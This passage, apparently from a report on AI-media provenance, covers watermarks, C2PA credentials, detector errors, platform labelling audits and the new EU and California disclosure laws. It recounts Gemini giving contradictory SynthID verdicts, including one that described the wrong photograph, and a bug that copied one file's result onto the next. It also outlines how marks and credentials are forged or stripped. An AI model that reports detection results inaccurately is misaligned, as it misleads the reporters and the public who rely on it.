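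None of the 14 methods was both highly accurate and resistant to every kind of attack. In several cases, ordinary resizing or compression spoiled the evidence. This is another reason to distrust an AI classifier's guess about which generator made a picture. These results do not measure SynthID, which its designers trained to survive such edits. The Edinburgh researchers recommend combining better trace analysis with watermarks.

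Google has considered a stronger defence against forgery. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company could store a compact summary of every image it generates, and accept a watermark as genuine only if the image also matches a stored summary. If a forger added the watermark to a real photograph, the photograph would fail this check. But storing and searching the summaries is expensive, and false matches increase as the database grows, so a company might have to delete old entries. Nothing indicates that the public detector makes this check.

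For now, the best response to a suspected forgery is to look for an earlier copy. If the first version of the mayor's video has no watermark and a later one does, someone may have added the mark afterwards, through an attack or by editing the video with an AI tool. The comparison works best when the earlier copy is also clearer, because a poor copy could have lost a genuine mark. The original file on the phone that recorded the conversation would be better still.

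### Logos that people can see

Visible marks can also be removed or forged, and doing so takes less skill. OpenAI's early image generator DALL-E 2 put a row of coloured squares on its pictures, and Gowal and colleagues note that OpenAI allowed users to remove it. OpenAI later put a visible logo on videos from Sora, its video generator. People removed the logo from AI-generated clips, and others added it to real ones.

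Added logos confuse viewers more than missing ones do. A viewer who sees no logo may still look for other signs of AI, but one who sees "Sora" on a clip appears to have confirmation from the company that made it. Anyone who can overlay an image on a video can create that impression. A supporter of the mayor could add the logo to the bypass video in a few minutes, without knowing anything about watermark detectors.

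A missing invisible mark would not show that the logo is false. OpenAI's announcements about SynthID cover images and audio but do not mention video, so a genuine Sora clip might not have the mark in its pictures either. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to Sora videos, and a valid credential would support the logo. However, many clips lose their credentials when people repost them. An older copy without the logo would be more helpful, provided the reporter can show that nobody had cropped or edited the logo out of it.

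### If the mark identified an account

A watermark could help identify the operator of an AI tool if its payload contained an account number. SynthID-O's payload holds 136 bits, more than enough to give each of a company's customers a unique number. A bigger obstacle than size is that edits can damage the payload. In Google's tests, the decoder read an average of 99.59% of the bits correctly after everyday edits. If errors were independent, all 136 bits would be correct in only about 57% of images. A company would have to repeat information within the payload or, as Jiang and colleagues propose, look for the account whose number was the closest match.

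Comparing an image with many account numbers also makes a false match more likely. In the 256-bit example, a service with 100 million accounts would compare each image with 100 million different marks. The probability that an unmarked image matched at least one of them could be as high as one in 40 million, even with perfectly random bits. At a million checks a day, even that small probability could produce a false match about every six weeks, linking the image to a real customer.

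Neither Google nor OpenAI is publicly known to put account identifiers in its watermarks. Gowal and colleagues write that payloads can serve different models, users and deployments, but do not say that Google encodes individual accounts. The sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, has fields for the model and the time of generation, but none for a user. The sample shows only what OpenAI tells the person making the check, and the payload could contain more. OpenAI might not need an identifier, because an exact time and the image itself could help it find the right entry in its logs.

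An account number in the mayor's video would help investigators considerably in identifying its maker. If the account was in Pete's name, his confession would become much more credible, although someone else might have used the account. If it was in another name, he would have to explain why. The number would not show who ran Bypass Watch or who first posted the video. Anyone who could copy such a mark could also make a particular person look responsible for an image they had never seen.

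## When the signals are wrong or contradict each other

On 22 January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. It was clear who had published the tearful picture, but reporters at The Intercept, an American news site, wanted to know whether Google's AI had altered it. They got three different answers from Google's software.

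### Three answers about one picture

The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes each attempt. Google's dedicated SynthID detector was not yet open to the public, so the reporters followed the company's advice and asked its chatbot, Gemini. They uploaded the file from the White House account, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. According to Gemini, SynthID showed that Google AI had probably generated or modified the first two, while Noem's picture appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story saying the White House had used Google's AI.

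A few hours later, a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company could not reproduce the result and asked them to try again. This time Gemini's answer did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which was true only of Noem's version. A third attempt, less than an hour later, produced an answer that cited SynthID again but now stated that Google AI had not made the image, though another company's AI might have.

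Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first prompt. The reporters had not kept it, but they described it and supplied the files so that Google could search its logs. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager at Google, said nobody there had been able to replicate the first result. She eventually wrote that she had nothing for the reporters.

The Intercept could not tell whether Gemini's first answer had reported a nonexistent watermark or its third had missed a real one. In the first attempt, the reporters uploaded both versions, so Gemini could have inferred from the pictures alone that someone had altered one of them, and then described its guess in forensic language. The reporters could have ruled this out by uploading only the White House file.

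### The earlier photograph

Comparing the two versions was much more useful. They showed the same moment with different expressions on the same face, so someone must have altered at least one of them. The comparison could not show which, but other evidence did. Noem's version had appeared first. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, told The Intercept that she had not been crying. When the reporters asked the White House about the picture, a spokesperson replied, "The memes will continue," and did not dispute that it was doctored.

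This evidence answers two of the five questions from the bypass case: whether the picture is genuine and who put it into circulation. Which tool made the change and who operated it are still unknown. These gaps hardly matter to most readers, because an official account published a false picture of a woman under arrest and the White House stood by it. Only the claim about Google came into doubt, and no other part of the story depended on Gemini.

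An earlier version is not always available, and a wholly generated picture has no original. A watermark is most valuable in cases like the supposed arrest photograph of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, which The Intercept says SynthID had recently helped expose as AI-generated.

### A chatbot that repeated its first result

In July 2026, the fact-checking website Lead Stories found a fault that could produce both kinds of error. While checking a video, its staff got a positive SynthID result from Gemini in one chat and negative results for the same file in later ones. Schenk's *Warning* describes how they found the cause.

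They made a picture of a robot with Gemini and photographed a human fact-checker with a phone, then made a short video of each. They opened four separate chats. In two they uploaded a real file first and an AI-generated one second, and in the other two they reversed the order. Each time they asked whether the file had a SynthID watermark. In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the same result as the first, so it reported no watermark in two AI-generated files and a watermark in two real ones. After every question, a graphic indicated that Gemini was contacting a detection tool. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it occurred even when the first file was a picture and the second a video.

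The fault could have misled a careful reporter who, as a precaution, tested the detector on a picture known to be AI-generated before checking a suspicious one in the same chat. Gemini would have told her that the suspicious picture was marked too, whether or not it was.

Schenk suspected that the results were getting mixed up on their way from the detector to the chatbot, and advised users to open a new chat for every file. On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories by email that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. The email, as Lead Stories quoted it, did not give a cause.

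The same fault does not explain The Intercept's results very well. Gemini's first answer distinguished between files in one chat rather than repeating a result. The second answer, which described a stoic activist, does look like a description of the wrong file, but the software may have changed a good deal between January and July.

Casey Newton had also relied on Gemini in January when he checked the food-delivery hoaxer's badge. His finding is still sound, because The Verge got a similar result from Gemini for its copy of a badge and Uber said no such badges existed.

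### Real photographs that the detector flagged

The standalone detector that Kohli announced on 7 October removed the chatbot from the process, but the detector itself could still misread images. Two weeks later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The images appeared to be real, and the people who posted them said they were not AI. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

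A result like this can come about in at least three ways, and they call for different checks.

| What happened | Is the detector's reading right? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reported a watermark in an unmarked photograph | No | Test the camera original and other pictures from the same camera and scene |
| A chatbot misreported what the detector found | Yes | Use the standalone detector, or a new chat for each file |
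| Someone edited a real photograph with an AI tool | Yes | Compare the posted picture with the camera original, and ask everyone who handled it |

If the detector also flags the camera original and several neighbouring frames, something about the camera or the scene is probably causing a false positive. If it flags only the posted version, that suggests a later edit, as it would with two copies of the mayor's video.

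A politician's denial cannot settle whether AI was used. The politician may be lying, or may not know that an aide used a phone's editing software to remove a litter bin from the background. In the second case, an honest denial and a correct reading of the signals would conflict only because people hear "AI" and think of an invented scene.

Google has acknowledged that a watermark cannot show whether AI created a whole image or modified an existing one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. The guide also describes a picture of a supposed event in Birmingham that Google's reverse image search flagged as "Made with Google AI". This notice would have been badly misleading if Google's AI had only retouched a real photograph. The detector's phrase "made or edited" is better, but a headline could easily leave out "or edited".

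Five flagged pictures are not enough to calculate an error rate without knowing how many genuine pictures went through the detector. Even when the error rate is low, many of the flags can be wrong if nearly all the pictures checked are real. Suppose an editor runs 10,000 pictures from politicians' accounts through a detector that never misses a watermark and wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand. If 20 of the pictures have the watermark, the detector will flag those 20 and about ten others, so a third of its flags will be wrong. If half the pictures had the watermark, only about one flag in a thousand would be wrong. A flag is therefore much more likely to be right for a picture that was already suspicious than for one picked up in a routine check.

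Google's update helps people who check a picture now, but not those who have already seen a screenshot of the old result. A politician's opponents could keep sharing that screenshot for years.

### Second opinions from classifiers and chatbots

An editor who distrusts one result may try other tools. At the start of December 2026, pictures that appeared to show President Donald Trump kissing his assistant on a golf course were circulating on Threads, X and Instagram. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, reports that the AI classifier ZeroGPT rated them "93% real" and that a second classifier also rated them real with high confidence. Google's SynthID detector, however, found an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools.

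A majority vote would have given the wrong answer, "real", by two to one. Classifiers can easily mislabel pictures from a new or unusual generator, while accidental watermark matches should be rare, so a positive watermark result should normally outweigh any number of classifiers that label a picture natural.

Based on Google's account of watermarks, the mark could also have come from an edit to a real photograph. Either way, the pictures were not evidence of a kiss. Novak points out that a simpler check, comparing them with photographs of the assistant, also shows that the woman is someone else.

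ZeroGPT also makes the opposite mistake, flagging real images as AI. Its chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause this, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. The tool is therefore least reliable on some of the pictures people most want to check. Another company, ScamAI, advertises 95.3% accuracy on its website. If its tool were equally accurate on real and synthetic pictures, it would still wrongly flag about one in 21 real photographs.

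A chatbot is less useful as a second opinion when it relies on what others have published. In an analysis of chatbot errors, Full Fact found that Grok, the chatbot on X, and one Gemini model correctly debunked two false claims about images by referring to Full Fact's own articles. An editor who took such an answer as confirmation would be counting the same fact-check twice. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had not tested the ordinary version of ChatGPT and had given the models links to social media posts rather than the underlying files. The second objection also matters to users, because a chatbot that receives only a link may never examine the picture.

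Two detectors can disagree about a picture and both be right. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, so its detector can find nothing in a picture that Google's detector flags. Two copies of one picture can also give different results. EBU (2026), a survey of detectors by the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID failed on a photograph of a screen showing an image made with Google AI. It also describes a Reuters test in July in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

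### A signed record that left out the AI

A harder conflict arises when a file's valid Content Credential contradicts its AI watermark. Alexander Nemecek and three colleagues deliberately created this conflict in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026.

They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a freely downloadable model, after turning off its built-in watermark. They then added Pixel Seal, a 256-bit invisible watermark from Meta. Their detector counted the watermark as present if more than three quarters of the bits matched.

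Next, they signed the watermarked images with two manifests. The honest manifest stated that an AI model had created the picture, and named the model. The misleading one stated that someone had edited the picture in "PhotoEditor/2.0", and left out the field that would have shown its AI origin. The researchers used the same certificate and key for both. They broke no cryptography, and they argue that the C2PA specification permits the omission because it does not require signers to disclose AI generation. As with the Nikon camera, a genuine signature was attached to a misleading statement.

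All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the signature check and still had the watermark. The researchers also uploaded one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. The site displayed it as AI-generated when it had the honest manifest. With the misleading manifest, the picture appeared as human-edited with no mention of AI, because the validator does not check for watermarks.

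The two signals can combine in four ways:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | Neither signal gives any information | The watermark is evidence of AI, with no record to confirm or contradict it |
| **Valid manifest** | The manifest is the only evidence, as with a signed camera photograph | The signals agree if the manifest discloses AI, and conflict if it does not |

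Nemecek and colleagues call a file whose signals conflict an "authenticated fake". They propose a joint check in which software reads the manifest, looks for the watermark and flags the file if it has both but the manifest doesn't mention AI.

They tested it on 3,500 images, all derived from the original 500. One set had no signals, one had only a watermark, one had a watermark and the honest manifest, and one had a watermark and the misleading manifest. For three more sets, they damaged the watermarked images before adding the misleading manifest. They compressed one set, cropped and resized another, and shrank, compressed and enlarged the third, as might happen to a screenshot on social media. At least 90% of the watermark's bits survived in every watermarked image. The joint check classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with conflicting signals.

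### How much the perfect score means

The 100% result shows that software can compare two intact signals and apply a simple rule, but not how often the rule would be right about pictures in circulation. The researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, used one very robust watermark, and tested only still images. Someone checking a picture outside the experiment may not know which company's watermark to look for. If a forger had removed the watermark, or a weaker one had not survived, the misleading manifest would have been the only evidence left. The researchers consider that more dangerous than a visible conflict.

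The study also left out a combination that newsrooms badly need to test, a valid manifest with no watermark. All its pictures were AI-generated, so it included no signed photographs from real cameras. This gap matters because of the errors that Full Fact found. If a detector wrongly reported a watermark in a press photograph with an accurate camera record, the joint check would label the photograph an authenticated fake. It would give the same label to a photograph of a real event if someone had retouched it with AI and signed it only as "edited". "Conflict, cause unknown" would be a fairer label.

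Another limit is that the researchers issued their own certificate, so Content Credentials Verify warned that it did not recognise the issuer. As they point out, a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning, but it might also be harder to use in this way. They could write whatever they liked in the manifest with their own certificate, whereas a forger using approved software has to get that software to write the misleading record. Nemecek and colleagues describe how this could happen if someone lightly edited a watermarked image in Photoshop and exported it with a credential, but they did not test this in their experiment.

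They knew of no working system that compared the two signals. Since then, several companies have begun to look for both. According to EBU, OpenAI's checker reads C2PA metadata as well as the watermark, Google has added Content Credentials to Gemini, and TikTok's preview detector uses both kinds of signal. Even when a tool finds both, a user who sees a reassuring metadata record beside a positive watermark result still needs to know that they conflict.

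The researchers suggest that C2PA could require editing software to look for a watermark before it signs a picture. This would prevent some misleading records, but only if the software could detect every important watermark. Companies would have to share their detectors widely, which would also give forgers more chances to test their attacks.

### Microsoft's case for linking the signals

Young and colleagues' 2026 study for Microsoft examined signed records, invisible watermarks and fingerprints in images, audio and video. Microsoft's summary of the study, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, identifies two routes to what it calls high-confidence authentication. One is a C2PA manifest made and signed in a highly secure environment. The other adds an invisible watermark linked to the manifest, so that a validator can recover the manifest if someone removes it.

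Nemecek's pictures lacked this link. Their watermark could show that a picture was AI-generated, but it did not lead to a record of how it was made. Suppose the AI tool had also stored an accurate manifest online and put its identifier in the watermark. A forger could still have attached a misleading manifest to the file, but the watermark would have led a validator to the original record. The reader would then have had an explanation of the conflict as well as a warning about it.

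Microsoft does not think fingerprints can support high-confidence authentication, and warns that using them at scale can be expensive, but it considers them useful for manual investigations. For instance, a fingerprint search might have helped someone who had seen only the White House picture find Noem's.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it is not a neutral judge of the standard. Microsoft's conclusions also depend on how well validators work, and Golaszewski and colleagues found that some validators accept signatures made with revoked keys. A linked watermark cannot correct this error and may even lead a validator back to a record it should have rejected.

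The study also warns of "sociotechnical provenance attacks", which target viewers' interpretation by making synthetic media appear authentic or authentic media appear synthetic. The misleading manifests in Nemecek's experiment would be quite effective at making synthetic media appear authentic.

Making real media look synthetic may be easier still. An ally who wanted to discredit a genuine video of the mayor could use an AI tool to repaint a patch of wall in the background. The tool would add a real watermark, so the ally would not need to forge one. A detector would then correctly report that AI had made or edited at least part of the ally's copy.

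Microsoft recommends interfaces that show people where a picture was edited. This would help a lot here, since a repainted wall is no reason to doubt what the mayor said. Microsoft also recommends distinguishing high-confidence signals from weaker ones, and warns that people may trust a visible mark without ever opening the validator. Linking the signals would help less, because a recording from an ordinary phone has no signed record to link to. Such recordings, when leaked, are probably the easiest for a politician to dismiss.

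### Do false denials work?

The mayor would gain only if voters believed the denial. Chesney and Citron predicted that voters increasingly would. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in total.

The participants learned about real political scandals and saw invented responses from the politicians, some of which falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The researchers expected that such a claim could work either by making people unsure what was true or by rallying the politician's supporters against opponents and the media.

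Both approaches increased support for the politician across party lines. Claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising or staying silent, which gives a guilty politician an incentive to lie. But the false claims helped mainly when participants had read about the scandal, and were largely ineffective when participants had seen video evidence. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

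The liar's dividend appeared in these experiments, but it was largest for written reports, the medium that deepfakes affect least. Politicians could deny such reports long before anyone could synthesise a video. The experiments gave little support to Chesney and Citron's more specific fear that knowledge of deepfakes would make genuine video easy to dismiss.

That result may not last. Convincing synthetic video is far more common now than it was during the experiments, and viewers who have been fooled several times may be readier to doubt a real clip. Official accounts that publish doctored pictures could add to the doubt, because people who remember the White House's version of Levy Armstrong's arrest have a fair reason to question its next photograph. On the other hand, a survey measures what people think shortly after they hear a denial, while in a real scandal reporters have weeks to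 find witnesses and original files.

The experiments also tested a politician's denial with no supporting evidence. The mayor with the repainted wall would have a positive result from a public detector as support, and Full Fact's five pictures suggest that a politician might get one without an ally's help. Researchers could measure how much difference such a result makes by showing people a genuine video and a denial, and giving half of them a misleading detector result as well.

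## Disclosure labels: platform rules and the laws of August 2026

Few people who see the bypass video in their feed will upload it to a detector. At best, most will see a short notice from the platform that AI made or altered it. Platforms have promised such disclosure labels for years but add them unevenly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union and California have required AI companies to mark what their tools produce, which should help platforms identify what to label. But both sets of rules are mainly about whether someone used AI, and much less about who used it.

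### Three ways a post gets a label

The uploader can declare the use of AI, usually by ticking a box. The platform can also read a signal that an AI tool left in the file, such as a C2PA manifest, a simpler metadata field or a watermark, or it can run its own AI-detection classifier on the upload.

A declaration is only the publisher's own statement, so viewers can weigh a label properly only if its wording shows where it came from.

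The platforms set many of their rules for uploaders in 2023 and 2024. In March 2024, YouTube told creators to disclose realistic scenes that they had made or altered with AI. It exempted obvious fantasy, beauty filters and the use of AI to draft a script. Creators who repeatedly failed to disclose could lose their videos or their share of advertising revenue. TikTok already required labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Meta said it would require users to declare photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio made with AI, and might penalize those who didn't, but it planned to label still images itself using signals in the files. LinkedIn started by displaying Content Credentials. X had a narrower rule, dating from its time as Twitter, against deceptively altered media that was likely to cause harm.

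Declarations work best for people who don't intend to deceive anyone. Losing advertising revenue may worry a professional creator, but it won't worry someone who opened an account called Bypass Watch last week.

A false declaration can also discredit a genuine video. An ally of the mayor could repost the video and tick the box that labels it AI-generated, which takes less skill than forging a watermark.

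### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested in October 2025 whether platforms were labelling AI-generated content as promised. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (about 33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings but described labelling as a work in progress.

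In March 2026, Indicator ran a second audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before, but the best platforms still failed to label a third of the posts. IPTC, which maintains one of the metadata formats involved, compared the results with the signals each platform seemed to read.

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 | Signals it recognised or missed |
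|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read C2PA records, but not the metadata field that Meta AI uses |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read both, but not Google's version of the C2PA record |
| YouTube | About half | Recognised all of OpenAI's files, but not Meta AI's |
| TikTok | About a third | Did not recognise Meta AI's files |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Read the field that Meta AI uses, but apparently not C2PA records |

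### Where the labels got lost

Mismatched formats caused much of the trouble. OpenAI and Google both labelled files as AI-generated inside a C2PA manifest, but they used different versions of the standard. Meta AI used the same vocabulary in an ordinary metadata field for photographs. LinkedIn therefore recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. If the three companies supplied similar numbers of files, each platform would have scored 67% by missing one company's files.

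Meta's position was especially odd because it sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet its generator did not seem to add Content Credentials and Instagram did not seem to read them. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both places, so that a platform that reads only one will still find it.

After the first audit, Claire Leibowicz of the nonprofit Partnership on AI urged the companies to name any technical obstacles so that others could help solve them. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks the companies only need the will to act. The March results mostly support Quinn, because whenever one platform missed a signal, another could read it. But agreeing on formats still takes coordination, and a platform cannot fix another company's generator.

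Metadata can also go missing when a file moves. Platforms often make a smaller copy of each upload, and that copy may not include the metadata. If the platform reads the metadata before making the copy, it can still label the post. But anyone who downloads the copy gets a file without metadata, so the next platform won't have metadata to read. In Indicator's second audit, the device used for uploading affected the result, which may mean that some files lost their metadata before they reached the platform.

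A platform may also have the information and not show it. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped build C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes used it only internally.

Both audits tested easy cases. The second used well-known tools whose output usually has some kind of mark, and nobody tried to remove the marks. Neither audit included genuine photographs, so they do not measure how often platforms label real pictures as AI-generated.

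Maurice Jakesch, who studies the social effects of computing at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned that inconsistent labels could affect trust in unexpected ways. For example, people who often see labels on AI pictures may assume that an unlabelled picture is a photograph.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

European law gives separate duties to providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, sets out what each must do.

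**Providers** must put detectable, machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. The main exceptions are tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that the public must have a means of detecting the marks. The marks should withstand ordinary editing and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible. Regulators will probably have to accept marks that a determined person can remove, because some attacks on watermarks have worked well.

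The rule requires anyone who releases a complete image generator to mark its output, even if the software is free. People who publish only the underlying model, for others to build into their own software, don't have to do this, though the Commission encourages it.

**Deployers** must tell viewers that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated, no later than when they first see it. The label has to be noticeable without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's invisible watermark. The Commission's definition of a deepfake covers realistic images, audio and video that would mislead the audience, whether the people or events shown are real or could only plausibly exist. The publicity pictures of the Velvet Sundown's four imaginary musicians might therefore count as deepfakes.

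The law exempts authorised police work and sets a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Their notice must not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

Suppose the bypass runs through a town in the EU, and a resident made the video of the mayor at home for fun. Thousands of voters could watch it without seeing a label, and nobody would have broken the AI Act. The Commission treats deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and share on social media as personal use, so the resident would not have to label the video. Bypass Watch would have no duty either if it had only found the video and reposted it, because it had not used the AI system. The platform would be exempt because a company that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer.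 Only the company behind the video generator would have a duty under Article 50, and an invisible mark would satisfy it.

Other laws, including those on defamation and on large platforms, could still apply. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court might decide that a video meant to influence a council vote is not a "purely personal" project. The case would be much clearer if a paid campaign consultant had made the video. Someone like Steve Kramer, who arranged the Biden robocall, would have to label the recording because it was part of his work.

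The rule can also apply to professional users outside the EU, and posting a deepfake on the open internet may be enough to bring them under it. It probably applies to the operators of Overload, but a regulator has to identify people before it can fine them. Enforcing the duty to label therefore depends on attribution, and often nobody knows who made the files that most need a label.

### Invented authors and AI agents

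AI-written text needs a visible label only if a deployer publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer has to examine the substance, for instance by checking facts and sources, and not just the spelling.

*Hypnocracy* would probably qualify for this exemption today, because Andrea Colamedici worked on the text himself and his own company published it. Most readers felt deceived about who had produced the book, but the labelling rule covers how a text is produced, so it would not have required him to admit that Jianwei Xun did not exist.

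Margaux Blanchard's article in Wired is a harder case. Freelance writing counts as professional use, so whoever wrote it with AI would have been a deployer. An editor worked on the story, but nobody fully fact-checked it. A regulator might decide that this review was too light to qualify for the exemption, but it would still have to identify the writer.

Under one part of the Commission's guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking rooms or answering emails, should be designed to disclose both that they are artificial and who they are acting for. If Pete had an agent write to the local paper, it should identify itself as Pete's. This would help a reporter who cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person. But the agent would have only the information Pete gave it, so if he gave a false name, the agent would repeat it.

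### The deadline of 2 December 2026

Deployers had to start labelling on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add marks and a means of detection. This grace period probably covered many of the best-known generators. Since it ended, a company can no longer defend a missing mark by saying that its product is old.

The Commission encourages deployers to label material made before 2 August but does not require it, so unmarked images from earlier years will stay in circulation. No known test published by 5 December measured how many providers had complied.

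National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office handles some of the largest cases, which under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large platforms.

Two bans also began on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Labelling the output would not exempt a system from either ban.

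### California's rules for AI companies and platforms

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and SB 1000 amended it with immediate effect on 30 September. As Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, the act had applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. It now applies to any company whose system is publicly accessible in California.

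CalMatters (2026) reproduces the text. As far as technically feasible, a provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. The disclosure has to contain:

- the provider's name, and the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The last item is new, and it is useful because Google's detector reports only that AI "made or edited" a picture. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the brightness do not trigger the duty.

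Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for their disclosures. SB 1000 removed their earlier duty to let users add a visible label, so California leaves visible notices mainly to the platforms, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027.

A second law of 30 September sets out those duties, and GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives its wording. The law applies to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must look for provenance data in the content they distribute and show users clearly whether it identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera or other device. They must also name the AI system or device and let users inspect the data. As far as technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip digital signatures or provenance data about the system from content that people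 upload or download.

Under this duty, Instagram could hardly have kept ignoring C2PA records in March 2026. The ban on stripping provenance data should also help when someone downloads a clip from one service and uploads it to another. But it will not help with screenshots, and platforms do not have to check for AI-generated content in files that have no provenance data.

| | European Union | California |
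|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Mark audio, images, video and text, and make the marks detectable | Put a hidden disclosure in audio, images and video, and offer a free checking tool |
| People who use AI | Label deepfakes and some text, if the use is professional | No general duty to label under this act |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 if they only host; encouraged to preserve marks | Show provenance data and not knowingly strip it, from January 2027 |
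| Some of the exceptions | Standard editing, authorised police work, reviewed text | Minor changes, some video games and, until 2029, assistive technology |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |

California's penalty is small for a large company. One that went a year without a checking tool would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day, but it could owe far more if each unmarked image counted as a violation.

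Two further Californian deadlines concern media that never passes through a provider's own website. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, sites offering AI systems for download may not knowingly offer any that omit the required disclosures. This could close some of the gap that the EU leaves for freely published models, although people who already have a model that omits disclosures can keep using it. From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in the state must include disclosures in recordings by default.

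### The missing detectors

Both laws rely on the public being able to check for the marks. In August 2026, soon after the rules took effect, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for tools that do this. According to Indicator, they surveyed thirteen companies that appeared to have enough users to meet California's original threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the image generator Midjourney, the avatar company HeyGen and the music generator Suno.

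Seven did not seem to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one correctly identified every test image from its own company's AI tool. This is a poor result, because recognising one's own mark ought to be much easier than recognising AI-generated images in general. The full exercise involved 243 tests.

Indicator pointed out that the lack of these tools seemed to breach Californian law. It is less clear whether it also breached EU law, because older systems still had four months to comply. Some companies may have improved since then. SB 1000 also lets a provider send users to someone else's tool, as long as that tool can read the provider's disclosures and meets the legal requirements. A shared detector would suit reporters better than thirteen separate ones, and the European Commission wants the industry to move towards one.

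California bars providers from making access to the tools depend on personal information beyond what the law strictly requires. Google asks users to sign in to its SynthID detector, so a regulator or a court may have to decide whether a reporter should need an account to check a picture.

### From a mark to a person

If every company followed these rules, an editor could usually find out which tool had produced a video. *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, describes a future in which synthetic media is "traceable by design", but the media would be traceable to the tool, not to the person who used it. Under California law, checking tools must display provenance data of a kind that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user.

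The unique identifier could still help a company find the right account in its logs. But California's listed duties do not include keeping those logs, and the European Commission says providers need not record a full history of each file. Telephone carriers, by contrast, must help trace a suspicious call.

China has gone further, with rules in force since September 2025 that require visible labels on much AI-generated content, along with hidden metadata that names the service and gives the content a reference number. Under separate rules from 2023, companies that offer deepfake tools must verify their users' real identities. If a user asks for a file without a visible label, the company may supply it but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. These rules give Chinese investigators a much better chance of tracing a file to a named person, but they also make it easier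 for officials to identify people who make political jokes.

California's platform rules may do more for publishers who want to be identified, because they will bar platforms from knowingly removing a broadcaster's signature.

### The filmmaker's name

Privacy advocates fear that systems for tracing AI will expose people who never used it. In Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), Mike Masnick discusses a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary maker installs editing software that supports C2PA and enters her name and email address. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later, she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, unaware that the file contains her name.

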